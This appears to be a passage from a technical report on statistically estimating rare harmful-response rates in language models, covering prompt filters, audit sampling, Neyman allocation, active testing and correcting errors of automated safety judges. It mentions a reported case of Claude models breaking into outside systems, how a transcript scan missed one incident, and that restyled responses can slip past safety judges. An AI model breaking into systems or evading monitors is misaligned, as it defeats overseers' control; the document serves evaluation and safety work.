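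A five-try filter would therefore have kept about 90% of Qwen's failure rate but lost 790 (51%) of the 1,554 prompts that failed in the longer run. For Gemma, it would have kept roughly four-fifths of the failure rate and lost 74% of the failing prompts. The failure rate falls much less than the number of failing prompts because the filter loses the prompts that fail least often. A developer estimating Qwen's harm per million responses could tolerate a 10% error, but one compiling a list of prompts to repair would miss half of them.

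Even 150 tries miss some prompts that can fail. Of the prompts that failed in the five-try run, seven of 771 for Qwen and eight of 84 for Gemma produced no failure in the 150-try run.

### Ranking the clean-looking prompts

Broadwater and Broadwater then asked which of the clean-looking prompts evaluators should test further. They trained a statistical model on the five-try results to predict how likely each prompt was to fail. The model combined many small decision trees, and its inputs were 1,024 numbers that represent a prompt's meaning and 35 simple measurements of its text, such as length and reading difficulty.

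To keep the test fair, the researchers divided the prompts into five groups and scored each group with a model trained on the other four. They kept prompts with the same intent in the same group, so that no model was trained on near-copies of the prompts it scored. They did not use the results of the 150-try run in training.

For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the riskiest tenth (40.8%) failed in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all the clean-looking prompts. That tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures, 2.54 times as many as expected in a random tenth (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of the 561 prompts in the riskiest tenth failed. These were 18.7% of the hidden failures, 1.87 times as many as expected in a random tenth (1.34 to 2.36).

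Following up the tenth of Qwen's clean-looking prompts ranked riskiest took about 74,000 queries, or 370 for each hidden failure found. Following up all of them would have taken 935 per failure. But the ranking would have been a poor basis for treating the other nine-tenths as safe, because they contained 589 of Qwen's 790 hidden failures and 174 of Gemma's 214.

Much simpler rankings did almost as well. The table shows how many times more hidden failures the top tenth of each ranking contained than a random tenth would.

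| Ranking rule | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that had failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression on meaning and text | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Decision trees on meaning and text | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Decision trees with test-set labels and links between prompts added | 2.50 | 2.06 |

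Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether the differences between rules could be due to chance. Which description of a prompt was useful also varied by model. The text measurements alone gave 2.48 for Qwen but only 1.12 for Gemma.

Both similarity rules and the trained models need examples of prompts that have already failed. There were 771 such prompts for Qwen and 84 for Gemma. Five tries on each of the bank-fraud prompts would produce an average of half a failure across the whole set, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. A predictive filter therefore has the least information when failures are rarest, which is also when a few tries per prompt reveal the least.

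The evidence from a second test set is weak. On 313 StrongREJECT prompts, with five tries and then 20 more, Qwen had only two hidden failures when given a basic safety instruction. The top tenth of the ranking contained one of them, five times the number expected by chance. Without the instruction, the top tenth contained three of 21, or 1.41 times the number expected. Under StrongREJECT's own scoring rules, it contained two of eight hidden failures with the instruction and two of 16 without it. The uncertainty intervals for all four comparisons included no improvement over chance.

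Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not establish safety. They also caution against treating the failure rate among the selected prompts as the rate for the whole population, since the ranking chose those prompts for their high risk. They tested the method only within existing test sets, so they don't know whether it would work on real users' prompts.

### How far the judge can be trusted

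The judge in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini. To check it, one of the two researchers scored 200 AIRBench responses, 100 from each model, without seeing the judge's labels. The researcher and the judge agreed on 80.0% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.598, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researcher agreed with 81.1% of the judge's failure labels, and the judge detected 76.0% of the failures the researcher found. In an earlier check, before the researcher had trained on the AIRBench rules, agreement was 74.1%.

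Of the 100 sampled responses that the judge had labelled safe and coherent, the human counted 19 as failures. If those 100 were typical of everything the judge passed, the true failure rates would be far higher than 7.5% and 0.63%.

False alarms also add up over 150 tries, as they could over the 10,000 samples per request that Angell and colleagues drew. One false alarm per 1,000 harmless responses would make about 14% of prompts that never fail look like hidden failures, close to the 16.0% observed for Qwen. Gemma's 3.8% suggests fewer false alarms on its responses. Since the same judge labelled both runs, the ranking may partly predict which prompts lead to responses that the judge mislabels.

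### Using a cheap stand-in

A cheap first judge can save much of the cost of running an expensive one. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes a two-stage system for detecting signs of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, such as a chatbot claiming to have emotions. A simple classifier checks each response for each sign and sends 27% of these response-sign pairs to a language-model judge. The combination had the best precision, but the language-model judge alone had the best recall, at 77.9%. The second stage can reject the first stage's false alarms, but it can't recover cases the first stage didn't send. Estimates were least certain for the rarest signs.

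When labels are expensive, a stand-in for the target model can help choose which test items to label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used small models to choose items for testing larger ones. When the small model was too weak, its choices were no better than random ones. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups items by how much a stand-in's answers vary in meaning and uses the stand-in to decide how many items to label in each group. This reduced the error for the same number of labels, and in theory the estimates are unbiased. This paper's experiments covered only questions with answers that a program can check or extract, so they don't show how well the method would work on open-ended harmful responses.

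In both cases, a poor stand-in mainly reduces efficiency. If evaluators use it as a hard filter instead, they miss every failure it does not predict. For example, a small model that never writes a convincing fraudulent message would rate every bank-fraud prompt as safe.

### Concentrated and spread-out risk

Selective testing can work very well when failures are common and a few items account for many of them. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Chowdhury (2026) studied a GPT-4o agent that handled airline customers' requests in 70 scenarios. They replayed 824 recorded runs to compare ways of choosing the next scenario, and gave failures more weight if the task involved payments or irreversible actions. Their method was a form of Thompson sampling that also used scenario features known before any run, such as whether a payment was required.

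With 50 runs, the adaptive method found 86% of the weighted failures that a tester who knew every result in advance could have found. A simpler rule, which usually chose the scenario with the highest product of severity and observed failure rate, found 82%, and an even split of the runs found 25%. In the full set of recordings, 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed. The even split used 34% of its runs on those scenarios, and the adaptive method used 2.8%.

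About 42% of recorded runs were failures, so one or two runs often exposed a bad scenario. The score also counted repeated failures of the same scenario, which rewards returning to a known problem over looking for a new one. Maji and Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. They advise evaluators to treat a scenario with few runs as unexamined rather than safe.

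A January 2026 study of human preference tests gives a more general account of when filtering pays. In these tests, people see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, asked whether concentrating the judgments on some types of prompt makes it easier to detect that people prefer one model. Let w_i be the share of prompts that belong to type i, and δ_i the amount by which the preference rate for that type differs from 50%. One judgment on that type provides information roughly proportional to δ_i². If type i gets N_i judgments, the total information is therefore roughly proportional to

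Σ N_i δ_i² = Σ (w_i δ_i²) × (N_i/w_i) ≥ (smallest N_i/w_i) × Σ w_i δ_i²

The total falls to this minimum when all the signal lies in the type with the fewest judgments relative to its share of prompts. With a proportional split, N_i/w_i is the same for every type, so no type is a weak spot. Lee proved that no other split can improve on this by more than a constant factor against the worst possible pattern of signal. Likewise, if evaluators using a red-teaming filter don't know where the risk lies, their worst-case protection depends on the category they test least.

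Concentrating the budget can still help if the signal isn't arranged in the worst possible way. The two-stage method that Lee studied works as follows:

1. Collect a small, equal number of judgments on every type of prompt.
2. Keep the 10% to 30% of types with the strongest apparent preference in either direction.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on those types.

In simulations, this method detected real differences more often than a proportional split when a few types held most of the signal. It didn't need to identify the best types exactly, as long as the ones it kept held more than their share of the signal. When all types were about equally informative, it did worse, because the first stage used up judgments without finding anything useful. Lee suggests using the method only if the top types hold at least 1.5 to 2 times their proportional share. For example, if evaluators keep 20% of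 the types, those should hold at least 30% to 40% of the signal.

On real data, the two-stage method gave small gains at best. Lee replayed human judgments from MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, for 15 pairs of models. The average chance of detecting a difference rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, but most pairs showed no gain. On Chatbot Arena, where users bring their own prompts, the method gave no average improvement and sometimes did worse. The signal there was spread across many kinds of prompt.

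All of the bank-fraud risk comes from 5.1% of the prompts, but this concentration helps only if the first stage can find those prompts. Lee recommends at least 10 × ln m judgments per type for m types. If each of the 1,000 prompts counted as a type, screening would take about 69,000 of the 100,000 queries. Keeping only the prompts that failed during screening would still discard about 48% of the risk. Nearly all of that loss would come from the fifty prompts that fail once in 1,000 tries, which each add very little risk but together account for a large share of it.

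### Slow starters

Researchers who train neural networks have long faced a similar problem when choosing hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, fixed before training. Training a network fully with every combination would take too much computation, so they often use successive halving, which is sequential halving with training time in place of tries. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that this works only if the rankings early and late in training largely agree. Otherwise the method drops candidates that look poor at first but would have ended up the best.

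How often this happens depends on the candidates and on how harsh the rule is. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), successive halving nearly always picked the best or second-best learning method from a set whose performance curves rarely cross as the training data grows. It did so less often with a set of five methods whose curves often cross. In *Don't Waste Your Time* (2024), a harsh rule for abandoning candidates early failed to match the result of full testing on about half the datasets, while a lenient rule failed on only a few.

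In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid discarding slow starters by predicting each candidate's final performance. Simply keeping more candidates worked better for the same amount of computing. Successive halving found the best candidate in all 100 trials when at least 32 of the 256 were kept to the end.

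Other results suggest that early stopping is often harmless in this field. Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, found that they could often judge candidates after one pass through the training data without losing much final performance. *Hyperband* (2016) calls aggressive early stopping generally safe for neural networks, but its method still runs several schedules, from harsh to lenient, because nobody knows beforehand which will work best.

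That reassurance doesn't apply to rare failures. A short trial helps to rank a briefly trained network because the network has a numerical score, but five harmless responses look the same whether a prompt's failure rate is zero or 1 in 1,000. Keeping more candidates also helps less when most of them are tied. If, after five tries, the bank-fraud evaluators kept an eighth of their prompts, the proportion that worked for Lin and colleagues, they would still discard about 77% of the risk.

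The consequences of a mistake also differ. Someone who drops the best network can use the second best, which may perform almost as well. But finding one dangerous prompt doesn't make up for missing another, because users can still send the one the evaluators missed.

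## How can evaluators use a filter without biasing the estimate?

A hard filter biases the estimate because the items it drops count as zero. Evaluators can avoid this by having the filter keep each item at random with a set retention probability. This probability can be low for items that look safe, but it must be above zero for every item that could fail. The evaluators then test the items they kept and divide each result by that item's retention probability. If they keep one in twenty of the safe-looking items, each failure among those kept counts as twenty.

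Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this rule for survey sampling in 1952. Let N be the number of items in the pool, π_i the retention probability of item i, and y_i its result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

estimate = (1/N) × Σ y_i/π_i, summed over the items kept

Item i contributes y_i/π_i with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is y_i whatever the value of π_i. The evaluators need to know these probabilities, so they have to draw the items at random. If a tester hand-picks a few safe-looking prompts to double-check, nobody can say how much weight each result should get. A random sample of the items that a filter would otherwise discard is called an audit sample.

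Suppose the company in the bank-fraud example collects 100,000 new prompts and wants to estimate how often its assistant fails on them. It has 10,000 queries and can try each prompt at most once. A filter flags 10% of the prompts as risky. Every flagged prompt has a failure rate of 0.01 and every other prompt a rate of 0.0001, but the evaluators don't know this. The population failure rate is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00109, and the flagged prompts account for 92% of it. Naive sampling would produce about 11 failures and a relative error of 30%.

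### How to divide the budget

Let W_h be group h's share of the prompts, p_h its failure rate and n_h the number of queries it gets. If the evaluators sample each group separately, the estimate has

variance = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, find the best allocation by asking how much one more query would help. An extra query in group h reduces the variance by

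W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/[n_h(n_h + 1)]

Each query should go wherever this reduction is largest, which gradually makes the reductions equal. When they are equal and the n_h are large, W_h√(p_h(1 − p_h))/n_h is the same for every group, so

n_h is proportional to W_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), or about W_h√p_h for rare failures

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. If a query in group h costs c_h, the evaluators also divide by √c_h.

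In the example, the flagged group gets a weight of 0.1 × √0.01 = 0.01 and the unflagged group 0.9 × √0.0001 = 0.009. The unflagged prompts should therefore get 0.009/0.019, or 47%, of the budget. The retention probabilities are about 53% for flagged prompts and 5.3% for the rest. Flagged prompts are a hundred times as likely to fail but only ten times as likely to be in the test, because the weights use the square root of the failure rate. The relative error is 17%, and naive sampling would need about 30,000 queries to match it.

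Nearly half the budget goes to unflagged prompts, which account for only 8% of the risk, because each failure among them has a large effect on the estimate. It counts as 19 failures, so it adds 0.00019 to the estimate, or 17% of the true rate. The evaluators can expect about 53 failures among the flagged prompts and only half a failure among the unflagged ones. In 62% of evaluations no unflagged prompt will fail, and the estimate will then be 8% too low on average. Spending less on the unflagged group would make failures in its sample even rarer and increase the amount each one adds to the estimate.

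### What a hard filter gains and risks

A hard filter would spend all 10,000 queries on the flagged prompts. Its average estimate is 0.001, which is 8% too low, but individual estimates vary around that average by only 9% of the true rate. The bias and variation together give a typical error of 12%, so the mean squared error is about half that of the best unbiased plan. If the evaluators cared only about mean squared error and knew that the unflagged rate was 0.0001, the hard filter would be the better choice.

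The evaluators don't know the failure rate among unflagged prompts, and a hard filter gives them no evidence about it. If that rate is 0.001, the population rate is 0.0019 and the hard filter misses 47% of the risk. The flagged prompts would produce the same results as before, so the evaluators would still report about 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0008 to 0.0012. Under Neyman allocation, they would expect about five failures among the unflagged prompts and have a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

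The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error, as a percentage of the true rate) for different ways of dividing the 10,000 queries.

| Queries on unflagged prompts | Error if their rate is 0.0001 | Error if their rate is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard filter) | 12% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 48% |
| 3,000 | 19% | 28% |
| 4,700 (Neyman allocation for 0.0001) | 17% | 23% |
| 9,000 (in proportion to group size) | 30% | 23% |

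A small audit sample can make the combined estimate less accurate than no audit. With 1,000 audit queries, one failure adds 0.0009 to the estimate, nearly doubling it. Evaluators who can't run a larger audit could instead report two numbers, an estimate for the flagged prompts and an upper limit for the rest. After 1,000 audit queries with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003 for the unflagged rate. The unflagged prompts could still add up to 0.0027 to the population rate, nearly three times as much as the flagged ones.

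### Estimating a rate and ruling one out

How many queries a filter saves depends on how much of the risk it captures. Suppose it flags a share f of the prompts, which account for a share s of all failures. For rare failures, Neyman allocation reduces the number of queries needed for a given precision by a factor of

1/[√(fs) + √((1 − f)(1 − s))]²

For a filter that flags 10% of the prompts, this gives:

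| Share of the risk in flagged prompts | Share of queries for unflagged prompts | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 75% | 1.25 times |
| 92% | 47% | 3 times |
| 99% | 23% | 6 times |
| 100% | 0% | 10 times |

A filter has to be very good before it saves many queries. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, the riskiest tenth of Qwen's clean-looking prompts contained 25.4% of the hidden failures. If all those hidden failures carried equal risk, flagging that tenth would save only about 4% of the queries needed to estimate their combined rate.

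The filter's savings nearly disappear when evaluators want to show that a failure rate is below a threshold. Suppose the company wants to show that the unflagged prompts, which make up 90% of the population, add less than 0.0001 to the population failure rate. If an audit of n unflagged prompts finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.9 × 3/n on their contribution, which reaches 0.0001 at n = 27,000. Without a filter, showing that the whole population rate is below 0.0001 would take 30,000 queries with no failures. The filter therefore saves only a tenth of the queries, and the flagged prompts still need their own test.

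A more accurate filter wouldn't reduce the 27,000 queries the audit needs, because the bound uses only the audit results. The audit may also find failures. At the true unflagged rate of 0.0001, the contribution is 0.00009, just under the limit, but an audit of 27,000 queries has only a 7% chance of finding no failures.

### When the pilot finds no failures

Neyman allocation requires knowing the failure rates that evaluators are trying to measure. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) calls it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed classifiers, because estimating each group's variance would itself take many labels. Evaluators usually work around this with a pilot study.

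When failures are rare, using a pilot to allocate queries can exclude unflagged prompts from further testing, as a hard filter would. If the evaluators in the example try 500 prompts from each group, they have a 95% chance of seeing no failures among the unflagged ones. If they see none, they estimate the unflagged rate as zero and the formula allocates that group no further queries, so no later result can correct the estimate.

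Morikawa and colleagues compared ways of allocating labels in a simulated pool of 100,000 items in five groups, with error rates from 2% to 35%. One rule always chose the group with the largest estimated reduction in variance. When it started from a small pilot, its mean squared error was up to 79 times that of an ideal allocation based on the true rates. The error of an equal split was at most 1.5 times that of the ideal allocation. In a test on a classifier of online comments, the rule's disadvantage grew from a factor of 1.8 with 100 labels to a factor of 34 with 2,000. The rule gave 1,506 of the 2,000 labels to the group where the classifier was least confident, while the ideal number was 703.

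Morikawa and colleagues' own method applies Thompson sampling to the groups' variances, so a group with few results sometimes gets a variance estimate high enough for it to be queried again. This kept the mean squared error within about 15% of the ideal in the simulation. But the lowest error rate tested was about 2%, so the tests don't show how the method handles rare failures. The researchers also recommend a minimum quota for each group.

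A simpler correction appears in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of auditing language model outputs. It adds half an event to the pilot count:

adjusted rate = (failures + 1/2)/(tries + 1)

After 500 tries without a failure, the adjusted rate for the unflagged prompts is about 0.001, ten times the true value. If the flagged prompts produced the expected five failures, the unflagged group would get 73% of the remaining 9,000 queries. The relative error would be 21%, even if evaluators left the pilot results out of the final estimate. Overestimating an uncertain rate is much less harmful than setting it to zero.

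Evaluators can also set a minimum selection probability directly. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) never lets an item's selection probability fall below a fifth of what uniform sampling would give it. In the example, this minimum would guarantee the unflagged prompts 1,800 queries. It also limits the variance from that group to about five times its value under naive sampling, much as a defensive mixture limits the weights in importance sampling. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), on auditing incorrect data labels, assigns 40% of the selection probability in proportion to group size, which would guarantee the unflagged prompts at least 3,600 queries.

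A floor that works for common errors can be far too high for rare ones. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, although the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result can't exceed 0.5. That value worked best among those tested on exam questions. In the two-group example, adding 0.75 would send 89% of the queries to the unflagged prompts and give a relative error of 29%, hardly better than naive sampling.

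For rare failures, the floor is better based on the rate that would change the decision. If the company would delay release if it learned that unflagged prompts fail once in 1,000 tries, it should audit at least 3,000 of them, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate. As the earlier table shows, this raises the error from 17% to only 19% if the unflagged rate is actually 0.0001.

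Evaluators should fix the allocation before the main test. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on benchmark audits, permits variance-based allocation only if evaluators set it using pilot data, not the final results. If they keep reallocating queries in response to the results they will report, they reintroduce the biases found in best-arm identification.

Giving every prompt a nonzero chance of being kept removes the bias but doesn't make the estimate precise. Suppose the evaluators try each of the original 1,000 bank-fraud prompts five times, then keep a random tenth of those with no failures and try each of these 950 more times. Multiplying the results by ten gives an unbiased estimate with a relative error of about 137%. The worst prompt accounts for half the risk but usually produces no failures in the first five tries, so the evaluators will probably either drop it or count it ten times. Trying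 every prompt 95 more times instead would take the same number of queries but reduce the relative error to 32%. When the prompts are already written, evaluators should reduce the number of tries per prompt before dropping any prompts.

### Learning the filter from weaker systems

The best evidence that guided sampling works for rare failures comes from simulated robots and cars. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested controllers that drove a car around a track and others that kept a humanoid standing. The median humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to train a failure predictor. The researchers instead trained the predictor on records from earlier in each controller's training, when falls were more common.

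The predictor, f(x), estimates the probability that a run will fail from starting condition x, such as the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw a starting condition at random from the original distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), or draw again.
3. Run the controller and, if it fails, record 1/√f(x). Otherwise record zero.
4. Average the recorded values over all runs, then multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large random sample of starting conditions. This last step requires no further runs.

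The square root is Neyman's rule again, with each starting condition as its own group. Let f*(x) be the true failure probability and w(x) the importance weight. The variance is smallest when the average of w(x)²f*(x) over the altered distribution is smallest. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so

average of (w√f*)² ≥ (average of w√f*)²

The weights turn the right-hand side into the square of the average of √f* under the original distribution, which doesn't depend on how the evaluators sample. The two sides are equal when w(x)√f*(x) is constant, which happens when evaluators sample each starting condition in proportion to its original probability times √f*(x).

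Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. For driving, guided sampling needed 750 runs and naive sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, guided sampling needed 15,000 runs and naive sampling needed 510,000, or 34 times as many. They estimated the true rates from separate naive tests of 5 million driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs.

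A factor of three is still a loose standard, since a method that missed half the risk could meet it. Uesato and colleagues report that guided sampling kept its advantage when they changed the tolerance.

The savings were far larger for finding a single failure: 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The same experiments included something close to a hard filter, which tried only the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It found no failures for one humanoid controller, because the controller had learned to handle all of those conditions, so the researchers had to return to naive sampling.

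Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will usually be too low if the predictor rates some dangerous conditions as nearly safe. Training the predictor on weaker controllers helps because it tends to make its predicted failure probabilities too high. In the humanoid test, the predictor also assigned a failure probability close to one half to any pose unlike those in its training data, so these poses stayed in the test.

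Another suggested safeguard is to run naive sampling alongside the filter and use the naive estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it offers little protection when failures are too rare for naive sampling to find. The filter method also assumes that weak and strong versions of a model fail in related ways. Language model developers can learn from earlier versions of their models, but safety training may change which prompts cause failures as well as how often failures occur.

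### Active testing

Kossen and colleagues gave the name active testing to a similar method for choosing which test items to label. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how large the target model's error will be on each item, and items with larger predicted errors are more likely to be chosen. The method never picks the same item twice, so the weights differ slightly from those of Horvitz and Thompson. With N items in the pool and M labels in total, the weight of the m-th item chosen is

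v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

where q_m was its probability of selection at that step. If all the remaining items are equally likely, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1.

For image classifiers, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. In one test, Kossen and colleagues chose items using the target model's own uncertainty and did worse than random sampling, probably because that uncertainty was low for some of the model's worst mistakes. A simpler model of a different type worked best in that test.

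*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* applied the method to text classification, typically with 25% to 50% less error than random sampling. The method also chose items well without first running the target model on the whole pool, which matters in red-teaming because queries use up the budget as well as labels. In one case the method failed because some labels in the dataset were wrong. Of the 45 items on which the target model appeared to do worst, 75% were mislabelled, and the problem disappeared once the researchers removed the items with the largest apparent errors. Wrong labels from an unreliable judge could cause similar problems in red-teaming.

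*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* found that weighting items individually did no better than random sampling when models wrote out full answers. If the surrogate predicted that an item was easy and the target model got it wrong, that item received a huge weight. Sampling evenly within groups avoids this because all the items in a group share a weight. The grouped method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average). On one set of exam questions, it needed 144 labels instead of 200.

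None of these three studies tested rare failures. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro came closer, testing classifiers with error rates from 0.44% to 18.9%. They divided the budget among groups in proportion to size, then used importance sampling within each group. For a classifier of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones. But classifiers produce a confidence score for each item, which often shows where the errors are. Evaluators looking for harmful responses rarely have such a good signal.

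### Enclosing the failure region

Another approach allows the filter to make only mistakes that raise the estimate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) estimates the probability of a region that is certain to contain every failure. This probability is an upper bound on the failure rate, and it remains valid but becomes looser if the filter is poor.

The certainty comes from an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Each case is a list of numbers measured from zero, and if one case is a failure, so is any other case that is at least as extreme on every number. A harmless case therefore proves that every milder case is harmless too. The method has two stages:

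1. Collect failures and harmless cases by any means, and train a neural network to separate them. Then adjust its threshold until everything it calls safe is at least as mild as some case that proved harmless.
2. Estimate the probability of the remaining region by importance sampling, using a mixture with one proposal for each locally most likely way of entering it.

In a two-dimensional example with two routes to failure, the true probability was as low as 4 in a trillion trillion. A simple cross-entropy method found only one route and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its apparent relative error was usually below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The bounds from the new method always contained the true value, which the researchers could calculate because they knew the shape of the failure region. In a second test, on simulated crashes between two cars,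 naive sampling found no crashes, so there was no independent rate to check the bounds against. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) develop the same approach further in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*.

This is the only method here that guards against underestimates by design, and it was tested on extremely rare events. But the guarantee doesn't hold for language models, because prompts have no known ordering in which a more extreme prompt is always at least as dangerous. For example, a more explicit request for a fraudulent message may be easier for the assistant to recognize and refuse.

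## Which errors remain however the queries are spent?

The bank-fraud example has so far assumed that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that it catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 1,000. At a true failure rate of 0.0001, the share of responses it flags is

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

The evaluators would report eleven times the true rate. With 100,000 queries, their 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.0009 to 0.0013, and more queries would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

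### Correcting for the judge

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless responses it passes:

flagged share = rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the rate gives

rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

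In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0011 − 0.001)/0.999, or about 0.0001, which matches the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language-model judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled responses.

The denominator is known as Youden's J. The correction becomes unstable when J is small, so Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking J before trusting a corrected figure. J is 0.999 here, so that check would not reveal the problem. The instability at low rates comes from the numerator, which is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the evaluators took the false alarm rate to be 0.0012 instead of 0.001, the corrected failure rate would be negative.

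Evaluators would need 10 million human-labelled harmless responses to measure the judge's false alarm rate with a standard error of one tenth of the failure rate. With 10,000, the standard error would be about 0.0003, three times the failure rate. Even if they knew the false alarm rate exactly, the number of false alarms would vary randomly, so the corrected estimate from 100,000 queries would have a relative error of 105%, compared with 32% for a perfect judge.

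Published corrections have failed even when the rate being estimated was much higher than this. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge with a specificity of 96.8% and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of cases. With that rule, the estimated rate of a rare failure would often be exactly zero.

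*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that the correction stayed nearly unbiased even when positive cases were much more common or much rarer in the labelled set than in the test. The average bias was below 0.007, which is negligible for ordinary benchmarks, but a bias of 0.007 would be 70 times the bank-fraud rate.

A judge's error rates on one model may not hold for another. On biology questions, Fiedler found that one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. With a single calibration for both models, the comparison on those questions ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. When failures are rare, a much smaller difference in error rates can mislead evaluators. If a new version of the bank's assistant words its refusals differently and the false alarm rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, the flagged share will roughly halve even if the failure rate hasn't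 changed.

### Rechecking by hand

A more practical remedy is for people to read everything the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 110 responses, of which about ten are real failures. Removing the false alarms brings the relative error back to 32%.

Finding the failures that the judge missed takes far more reading than rechecking the responses it flagged. Suppose there are ten failures in 100,000 responses and the judge catches only 76% of failures, as the one in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* did. Two or three failures would then be among the nearly 99,900 unflagged responses. Reading a random 1,000 of those would have about a 2% chance of finding one. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with a missed-failure rate of up to 0.003, thirty times the true failure rate. Because people recheck only the responses that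 the judge flags, their count tends to understate the failure rate.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company missed an incident when it searched its records for runs in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. An automated search for runs with possible internet access led to a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The search had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the scan to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and a language model reviewed those and found no other incident as serious. The other 98% were checked only by the first stage.

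If the judge gives a graded score, people can at least read the borderline cases. Angell and colleagues used a judge with five possible scores and counted only the top two as failures, so missed failures may be more common among responses given the two scores just below.

### Searching for failures also finds judge mistakes

False alarms make up a larger share of the results when evaluators search for responses that the judge scores as harmful. Suppose one bank-fraud prompt never produces a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1 in 100 of its answers. Best-arm identification would rank it above a prompt with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Multilevel splitting would have the same problem if it used the judge's score to set its levels, because it would keep copying responses that the judge scores too highly.

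*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an idea of how common such mistakes are. It tested five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests and up to 10,000 tries per request for the method that samples most heavily. People labelled 6,642 of the responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%) and labelled the other 5,205 (78%) harmless. (The paper swaps these two percentages.) The labellers counted a response as harmful if it complied with the request, even if its instructions would not work, so a stricter standard such as "a usable fraudulent message" would have confirmed even fewer flags.

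The researchers also tested four other safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This result overstates how badly they would do on ordinary responses, because the first judge had wrongly flagged every harmless example in the subset. But a search for failures collects responses like these. The study can't show how many failures the first judge missed, since nobody labelled the responses it passed. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) did measure missed failures, and found that changing the style of responses could increase the share of harmful ones a safety judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points.

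### Judging responses from a proposal

Importance sampling gives the judge text from an altered model, which may read differently from the target model's text. In principle, the importance weights correct for this, because a fixed judge gives the same verdict on the same text whichever model wrote it. The weighted estimate therefore converges to the share of the target model's responses that the judge would flag, mistakes included. With only a few hundred draws, however, those mistakes appear very unevenly.

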